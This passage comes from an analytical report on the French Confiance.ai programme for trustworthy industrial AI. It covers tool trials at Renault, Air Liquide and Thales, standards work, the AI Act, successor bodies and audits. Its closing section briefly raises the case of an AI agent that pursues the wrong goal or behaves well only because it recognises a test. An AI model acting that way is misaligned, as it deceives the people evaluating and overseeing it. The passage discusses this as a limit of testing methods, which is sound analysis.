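The boundary also has to be settled, because the competition's announcement and evaluation protocol set different limits. The protocol allowed rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of 20 pixels. For a weld rotated by 20 degrees, a monitor must answer UNKNOWN under the announcement's limits, but that answer is an unnecessary abstention under the protocol's.

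### Explanations, data and devices

By early 2022 the programme had tried a dozen explanation methods, and Braunschweig and colleagues concluded that none fully solved the problem. The programme applied several to Renault's weld classifier, using libraries from ANITI and DEEL. One of these, occlusion, covers one part of a photograph at a time and records how much the model's answer changes. The results form a heat map showing which parts matter most.

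The map in the published example shows that the classifier based its result mainly on one part of the weld. A developer could use such a map to catch a model that relies on the background, and a quality manager might find it reassuring. But the example is an illustration, with no data on how often the maps were right or whether they helped inspectors find more defects. A model can also use the correct part of a weld and still misclassify it.

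The data-quality tools include DQM, a library by IRT SystemX, Atos and CEA that calculates some metrics from the data alone, such as diversity and representativeness, and others from the data and the model together. DebiAI looks for biases in datasets and compares models, while CEA-List's Pixano helps people annotate images. IRT SystemX reports that Naval Group and Valeo have built DQM into their own methods. In IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems*, Renault's Antoine Leblanc calls DebiAI and Pixano very useful because they are accessible and fit into different work environments. Neither account compares a model's performance before and after someone used the tools to improve its data.

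Such checks matter because defects are rare in Renault's dataset. Confiance AI counts 22,851 images of three types of weld seam, only 500 of which show defects. A model that answered "OK" every time would be right 97.8% of the time but miss every bad weld.

For embedded AI, Braunschweig and colleagues state the aim of preserving a model's properties on constrained hardware, but they report no result. Engineers often store a network's parameters with fewer digits to make it fit on a device, so the deployed model may differ slightly from the one they tested. Suppose a weld-inspection model flags a defect when its score exceeds 0.500, and rounding the parameters lowers one weld's score from 0.503 to 0.498. The factory version would then accept a weld that the workstation version rejected.

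Engineers can run the same images through the original network and its rounded version and count the disagreements. Comparing average accuracy is not enough, because the two versions can make the same number of mistakes on different welds. Even if they agree on every image tested, they may disagree on others. A formal proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the rounded one, which is a different mathematical function. CEA-List planned to apply its CAISAR work to embedded networks in a later programme, DeepGreen.

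### From six use cases to the factory

The *Confiance.ai" programme* release lists six initial use cases. Four of them involved images.

| Task | Partner |
|---|---|
| Understanding road scenes from cameras | Valeo |
| Interpreting aerial photographs | Airbus |
| Inspecting welds | Renault |
| Visual inspection of industrial parts | Safran |
| Forecasting gas demand | Air Liquide |
| Avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft | Airbus |

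A partner offering a use case had to give access to the data and involve the product owner. The use case also had to have an acceptability problem, meaning that some authority was unwilling to approve the feature. Companies could test the tools privately on cases they were unable to share. Braunschweig and colleagues thought these private cases almost more useful than the shared ones, because the tools had not been designed around them, but outsiders learn little from such tests.

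They also acknowledged that many features were still in development or at the proof-of-concept stage, and that partners did not expect to put them into critical systems soon. The first year's work focused on low-criticality applications, such as those with a human still in the loop. The trials are therefore better evidence of whether engineers could use the tools than of whether a critical system became safer.

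**Air Liquide's bottle counting** was a later addition. The company uses cameras to count its outdoor stock automatically, but it had trained the model mainly on sunny daytime images, and the counts were less accurate at night and in bad weather. The programme responded with NeuralDE, a library that cleans up images before they reach the counting model. IRT SystemX's *neural_de package* documents separate modules for night, rain, snow, blur and low resolution. NeuralDE makes night photographs look more like daytime ones, so Air Liquide could keep its counting model unchanged.

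IRT SystemX's *Boosting AI model performance in adverse conditions* (2025) reports that NeuralDE halved the night-time counting error and brought accuracy above 98%. If both figures use the same measure, the error fell from under 4% to under 2%, so the original model already counted at least about 96% correctly at night. The 2024 release calls the 98% figure "precision", which in the technical sense would exclude bottles the model missed. It also attributes part of the improvement to better handling of new data and a fuller set of training scenarios, so it is unclear how much the image transformation alone contributed. Neither account gives the number of test images or separate results for rain and snow.

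Martin Gonzalez, who led the project at IRT SystemX, says Air Liquide has deployed NeuralDE in production, which makes it the clearest case of industrial adoption among the three. However, a miscounted bottle mainly causes an inventory problem. In a critical system, NeuralDE would need a separate assurance case, because a program that removes snowflakes from a picture might also remove part of an object.

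**Renault's weld inspection** was the method's first end-to-end evaluation. The existing model worked well, but quality managers would not trust it at stations where an operator checked the welds, especially the critical ones, so the programme set out to build arguments that might persuade them. Engineers simulated dead pixels, loss of focus, motion blur and changes in lighting, and plotted the effect on the classifier's errors. They added the heat maps, the AIMOS ranking and monitoring tools.

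Braunschweig and colleagues acknowledged that, even with the robustness curves, someone at Renault had to decide which disturbances were realistic and how the results related to the factory's quality requirements. The published accounts give neither the classifier's original error rate nor its rate after the trial.

The later competition does put numbers on the errors. With its penalties (3,000 points for a missed defect, and 41 or 20 for an UNKNOWN on a bad or good weld) applied equally to every seam, the whole dataset would give these totals:

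- A model that always answers OK costs 1,500,000 points.
- A model that always answers UNKNOWN, and so leaves every weld to the operator, costs 467,520.
- A model that misses 150 of the 500 defective welds and makes no other mistake costs 450,000.

The formula rightly gives the useless model a poor score despite its 97.8% accuracy, but it also gives a slightly better score for missing 30% of the defects than for having a person inspect everything. These penalties are for a competition, and Renault may weigh a missed defect far more heavily in production.

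Before the competition opened in March 2025, its organisers wrote that an operator still inspected the welds. They hoped that AI could pre-validate some of them and reduce the operator's workload. CEA-List reported that Renault was planning to add AIMOS to its quality control, which is different from letting the classifier approve welds.

**Thales's detection of objects in aerial images** is the least documented of the three. Thales says it verified the algorithm's correctness, added synthetic images to the training data, and used the method's trust attributes and scores to evaluate and monitor performance. It gives no detection rate from before or after this work. It also does not describe the test images, which matters because a model can improve on synthetic images without improving on real ones. Thales called the work "initial steps" towards industrial rollout, so it had apparently not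 deployed the detector by March 2024.

These company accounts are good evidence that engineers applied the tools to real industrial problems and, in Air Liquide's case, that one tool reached production. They are weak evidence of how large the benefits were, because the people reporting the benefits had built or paid for the tools and published too little for anyone to repeat the measurement. The gas-demand paper provides stronger evidence of the benefits' size, though its authors also worked within the programme. IRT SystemX also reports a paper on TADkit in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and another on DQM.

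Doctoral theses might eventually supply more detail, but the 2024 release on the programme's results gives no total for them or for publications.

### One function in depth: KI-Absicherung

Germany had already started a narrower programme, KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance"). It ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of 41 million euros, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The federal economics ministry paid 19.2 million of this. Volkswagen led 24 partners, including BMW, Bosch and Valeo's German subsidiary, so Valeo took part in both countries' programmes.

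Confiance.ai tried its tools on many tasks in several industries, whereas the German partners worked on a single function, pedestrian detection. *KI Absicherung*, a project page by the Munich research institute fortiss, describes the aim as an example of a full safety argument and the process behind it. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) summarises the approach as finding the AI's weaknesses, making them measurable and mitigating them. For instance, if a detector tended to miss pedestrians behind parked cars, engineers would measure how often, try a remedy such as more training images of that kind, and measure again. Valeo's final report, *KI-Absicherung*, lists generating synthetic training and test data among its tasks.

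The argument would also include any remaining weaknesses. Fraunhofer IKS, another research partner, considered it particularly important to show the remaining risks openly when the AI could not always meet the safety requirements.

The German design made it possible to connect each test to one safety claim about one function, but it could not show whether the approach would work for welds or gas forecasts. The French design was better suited to testing that. But the French teams often tried different tools on different tasks, so their results are hard to combine into evidence for any one product.

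Fraunhofer IAIS describes the main outcome as an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument. The partners planned to take this consensus to standards committees, including the one working on ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. Fraunhofer IAIS does not report a reduction in missed pedestrians. A successor with 24 partners and 34.5 million euros runs from March 2025 to February 2028. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the successor's methodology should provide the basis for a uniform, traceable proof of safety that can help automated vehicles gain approval.

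## Standards, successor bodies and outside assessments

Cars and aircraft must satisfy laws and standards written outside Confiance.ai before they can enter service. Engineers from the programme can sit on a standards committee that uses none of their text, and even if the committee adopts it, an authority may not certify a product under it until much later. SystemX, Thales and the programme's successor association report plenty of committee work, but they name no standard that adopted the programme's text and no product that an authority certified based on its method.

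### How the method fits the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its technical obligations on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, these are AI systems that serve as safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts, and AI systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment or critical infrastructure. Suppliers' obligations for these systems overlap with the stages of the end-to-end method.

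| Article of the Act | Subject | What the method could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Managing risks throughout the life cycle | The operational design domain and the conditions under which the model fails |
| 10 | Relevant and representative data | The dataset specification, coverage figures and labelling history |
| 11 | Technical documentation | The file of evidence from each stage |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Monitoring records, such as out-of-domain scores |
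| 13 | Information for users | Measured accuracy and the limits of use |
| 14 | Human oversight | A rule that sends UNKNOWN answers to an operator |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results against stated tolerances |
| 72 | Monitoring after sale | The maintenance procedure and rules for collecting new data |

These matches are only by subject. A manufacturer could file something under every heading and still fail because its test set was too small. Cybersecurity is the clearest gap, since IRT SystemX lists it among the subjects for new research projects. The same 2025 brochure presents the method and tools as a way to design applications that comply with European rules. But IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) lists adapting them to the Act as an objective of a new project, so they did not yet fully fit it.

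The Act also has less direct force over the founders' products than their publicity suggests, and for many of the partners the sector's regulator matters more. Cars and aircraft remain under their own safety laws, and the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Systems used only for military purposes fall outside the Act, which would exclude much of what Naval Group and Thales make. Renault's weld-inspection system is probably not high-risk, because it checks car bodies in a factory and is not a safety component of the car.

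Under the EU AI Act's original text, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 in the listed areas and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. SystemX's June 2026 announcement still gives 2 August 2027, which may therefore be out of date.

### Committee seats and adopted text

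A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If such a standard included the programme's text, manufacturers across Europe would have a strong reason to use it. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI Act's standards. The Commission originally wanted them by 30 April 2025, according to a white paper by the Trustworthiness for AI in Defence Working Group. The committee missed that date, and its first draft for the Act, on quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025.

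SystemX says it played a "key role" in developing European standards for evaluating and certifying AI components, and that it takes part in ISO, CEN-CENELEC and AFNOR committees. The successor association has a working group that surveys the standards under development and organises contributions (European Trustworthy AI Association, *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering*, 2025). Neither organisation identifies a clause, a draft or the number of a standard that its experts changed. The claim to a key role needs at least that much evidence, because a committee may have dozens of members and each can truthfully say it contributed.

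Where the documents show a link, the standards influenced the programme, which took the overall structure of its end-to-end method from draft standards. This was sensible, since companies can more easily adopt a method that follows a forthcoming standard. But it also means that similarities between the method and the standards are not evidence that the programme shaped the standards.

In November 2025, the Cour des comptes listed among the open questions how France could have influence in standards bodies and get public and private representatives to agree. AFNOR had taken charge of the Grand Défi's standards pillar more than four years earlier.

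### Aviation

The founders have the most formal influence in aviation. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* states in a footnote that the company co-chairs WG-114 with Airbus. WG-114 is the AI working group of EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for European aviation. WG-114 and its American counterpart, SAE's G-34 committee, are preparing AS 6983, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI. Thales includes it among "existing (and incoming)" standards, and in June 2026 SystemX still described standards from these groups as "emerging".

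Two founders of Confiance.ai thus lead WG-114, the group writing the most relevant standard. There are also links between individuals. Emmanuelle Escorihuela, who chaired the programme's steering committee at its launch, wrote a 2023 paper on operational design domains in aviation with Fateh Kaakai, who co-wrote the Thales lifecycle. Ideas could easily have passed between the programme and the working group in either direction. But Thales and Airbus would probably have had senior positions in WG-114 without Confiance.ai, and the working group published its first statement of concerns in 2021, the year the programme began.

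The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs. Its first guidance on machine learning, also from 2021, covered only Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a human. A second issue in 2024 added Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. Applicants can use the guidance to see what evidence the agency is likely to expect, but it does not amount to approval of any method.

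Thales cites the 2021 guidance for the W-shaped lifecycle, which the programme also uses for learned components. The company's diagram of the W comes from the programme's Body of Knowledge. The programme therefore seems to have added activities, techniques and tools to an existing lifecycle. These additions are useful to engineers who have to carry out the steps, but they do not make the programme the source of aviation's approach.

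### What Thales took from the programme

Thales's lifecycle is the most detailed example of a founder building the programme's work into its own guidance. It reuses the programme's diagram, attributes of trustworthiness and approach to combining those attributes into a score. Juliette Mattioli, the first-named author, also led the programme's papers on scoring, so this is continuity rather than independent adoption.

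In the first V, engineers define the operational design domain by deriving it from the conditions in which the whole system must work and examining the conditions their data contain. This addresses the circularity that Awadid and colleagues found in many prototypes. If an aircraft must land in fog but the data contain none, comparing the two reveals the gap.

In the second V, engineers move the model to its final hardware, repeat the tests, and add new ones for memory, power and the longest time a calculation can take.

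Thales also describes a case where the full method does not work. An army uses a model to recognise tanks, and overnight the enemy covers its tanks with vegetation. The model starts to miss them and needs an update within hours. Thales calls going through the whole W for each such update "infeasible" because of the time and cost. It wants research with the authorities that approve systems into how much checking can be skipped and what risk that adds.

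Its other answer is runtime assurance: monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup or a reduced mode if something goes wrong. This shifts part of the safety argument from tests before deployment to safeguards afterwards. It helps only if the monitor detects the problem, and the monitor may classify a camouflaged tank as an ordinary bush, well inside the domain.

The criticism is credible because it comes from a company that helped build the method. It also applies outside defence, and Thales gives the example of delivery drones that encounter unexpected construction sites.

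### The Franco-German label

ActuIA reported an agreement between Confiance.ai and VDE, the German association for electrical and information technologies, to create a Franco-German label for trustworthy AI that would follow the coming standards for the AI Act. VDE was a well-placed partner because its head of digitalisation and AI, Sebastian Hallensleben, chaired JTC 21, according to EUREL, a federation of European engineering societies.

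To create a label, the partners would have had to settle matters that the scoring papers left open, such as the minimum for each attribute and who checks a company's figures. A label would also have given buyers something to compare. By the time the programme ended, the plan had become broader and vaguer. ActuIA's *Confiance.ai* reports that the successor body would contribute to a European scheme for evaluating and labelling AI systems and organisations, through a group called the AI Trust Alliance. Neither the article nor the association's November 2025 summary mentions VDE or a Franco-German label. The summary describes certification bodies as potential partners for pilots "ahead of standards", which suggests that certification was still at the preparatory stage.

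### From programme to association

Confiance.ai ended in September 2024. Its members then divided the remaining work into maintaining the results, continuing the research and selling services based on it. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation was to maintain the results. The French government presented the foundation as a way to make Confiance.ai international, with partners that included the Ethical AI Governance Group in the United States.

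After a year of incubation, the planned foundation was set up in Brussels in September 2025 as an international non-profit association, the European Trustworthy AI Association. Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and SystemX led the incubation, with support from France 2030, the state's investment plan. Airbus, Atos, Renault and Valeo, the other four industrial founders of Confiance.ai, were not among the leaders. This does not necessarily mean they lost interest. Renault's weld inspection was the subject of the 2025 challenge, and Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary, sells help with regulatory compliance.

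More than 30 organisations had joined by November 2025, including research laboratories in eight countries, so the association began smaller than Confiance.ai but more international. Members share the cost of maintaining the tools, training users and supporting engineers. The association does not publish the amount of state support or its members' fees in its summary, so it is hard to judge how long it could operate without public money.

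It inherited more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 engineering tools. During the incubation year it issued about 30 open-source releases. Even if each release covered a different tool, about 20 tools had none. Some may have needed no changes, but a company choosing software for a product with a twenty-year life would want to know which tools are still maintained.

The European Trustworthy AI Association also reports that the weld challenge drew more than a thousand submissions and that the best overall trust score rose from 30 to 85 in a few months. This is a rare case of outsiders working under the programme's assessment system, and it shows that the system can be used to run a competition. Some of the gain may have come from entrants learning how to score well under the formula.

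For 2026 the association planned to recruit members, add tools from them and contribute to standards. b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association* profiles it for an event that matches partners for EU research, and SystemX confirmed in June that it was maintaining the method and components. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from Britain's Responsible AI programme, RAi UK, includes a section on both organisations. A European Commission official presented the EU's AI strategy at the association's summit in September 2025, according to AIoD, an EU platform that offers its services to the association's members. These contacts give the association an audience in Europe, but the speech and shared platform do not mean that the Commission endorses the method.

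The programme has a small commercial side. CentraleSupélec and SystemX opened a specialised master's degree in trustworthy AI in September 2024 with 12 students. Sopra Steria offers services for putting AI into industrial use. The members also planned a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. That company is probably SafenAI, which IRT SystemX's *Artificial Intelligence* describes as a spin-off of CEA and SystemX.

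### CSIA and generative AI

SystemX launched its next project, Confiance dans les Systèmes d'IA ("Trust in AI Systems", or CSIA), in June 2026. The 48-month project will extend the method to hybrid AI, ANITI's speciality, and to generative AI, which Confiance.ai left out.

The consortium has nine members: Naval Group, Octopize, Safenai, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales, ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and SystemX. Four of them were industrial founders of Confiance.ai. Other partners can still join, according to SystemX's announcement, which gives no budget.

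About ten use cases are planned, and SystemX describes three. The first is a chatbot that answers questions about past flights. The second helps air traffic controllers allocate runways and order arrivals and departures. The third is software that proposes ship routes and learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results.

The chatbot differs most from the earlier work. A weld-inspection system gives one of three answers for each photograph, so engineers can count its errors. Users can ask the chatbot about last year's delays in hundreds of ways, several different replies may be correct, and a single reply may mix true and false statements. Engineers would have to decide which questions belong to the chatbot's domain, what counts as an error, and how to test its replies to questions outside that domain. SystemX says it aims to demonstrate and evaluate the chatbot's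 trust properties, but it has not yet published the measures.

It is also a cautious choice, because a wrong answer about an old flight is much less dangerous than a wrong instruction to a pilot. The runway tool is closer to a critical system, although controllers will still make the decisions.

CSIA is due to improve how companies express a system's "intended purpose", the AI Act's term for the use its supplier specifies. This is easy to state for an inspection system, but the supplier of a chatbot that can also write code or give medical advice has to say which of its abilities are part of that purpose. The project should finish in mid-2030, nearly two years after even the later date the Commission proposed for regulated products, so companies will need its compliance tools well before it ends.

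### What the auditors examined

A November 2025 report by the Cour des comptes, which is independent of the programme, states that Confiance.ai put more than a hundred software components online "at various levels of maturity" and published a white paper in 2022. The Cour did not test the tools or visit the factories where partners tried them, so its report confirms that they were delivered but not how well they work.

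The auditors' better-known evaluation, from April 2023, covered the research and higher-education part of France's AI strategy. The Grands Défis came under the economic part, which has had no comparable evaluation, according to the auditors' 2025 report. The state had planned 390 million euros for that part and committed 114 million, or 29%. It then launched the strategy's second phase without an overall assessment of the first. In 2025 the auditors still recommended a thorough evaluation of the main schemes since 2018.

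One finding supports the reason for creating Confiance.ai. A separate scheme, Challenges IA, funded AI projects at ten companies and seven public bodies, but the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. The auditors link this to the lack of a rigorous evaluation of robustness, which is the sort of evidence Confiance.ai was trying to help engineers produce. The finding shows a need for such work, but not that the programme met it.

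A later section of the report, on *IA de confiance* in 2023 to 2025, does not name Confiance.ai. That section covers newer funding, so the omission is not a judgement on the programme. It praises France for winning a place in all five EU calls for AI test facilities, and for creating INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that brings together four existing bodies, including LNE and Inria. INESIA had a planned budget of 36 million euros, none of which had been committed by 30 June 2025.

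The auditors' criticism of embedded AI also concerns other schemes. They call the situation "fragile", mainly because French makers of chips and components struggle to stand out and raise money. They say only that the real impact of DeepGreen, the programme that CEA-List chose for its next CAISAR work, remains to be assessed.

By then, "trustworthy AI" had come to mean much more than Cédric O's "AI for critical systems". The 2025 report uses the term for language-model rankings, secure cloud services and protection against disinformation, fraud and AI-assisted weapons. Higher government spending on "trustworthy AI" therefore doesn't necessarily mean more money for the problem Confiance.ai addressed.

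### Bounded tasks and general-purpose models

That wider meaning raises the objection that the largest risks from AI may come from general-purpose models, which the programme's method is not designed for. The only really harmful thing Renault's inspection system can do is approve a bad weld. Engineers can name that failure, estimate how often it happens and have a person check the system's decisions. The harmful failures of an AI agent that can write programs, send messages and use a company's computers don't fit on a short list. Each action changes the situation for the next, so no fixed set of test cases covers everything the agent may do.

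The kind of failure differs too. The programme's tests mostly check for mistakes under unusual conditions, such as blur or darkness. A robustness score would not show whether a capable agent understands its situation perfectly but pursues the wrong goal, or behaves well only because it recognises a test.

Most industrial AI still performs bounded tasks, and these systems can kill people without being generally intelligent. An aviation authority can't learn from progress in language models how often a runway detector fails in fog, so somebody has to collect that evidence. I see no conflict between the two fields, since they do different work on different systems.

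Engineers now use general-purpose AI to build bounded products, which makes the boundary between the two less clear. Thales describes AI tools that write requirements, generate test cases and produce code. If the same tool wrote a requirement and then checked it, one misunderstanding could pass through both steps unnoticed. Thales therefore recommends that a person, or a sufficiently different tool, validate each tool's output. It also wants a standard for qualifying such tools, modelled on aviation's existing standard for ordinary software tools.
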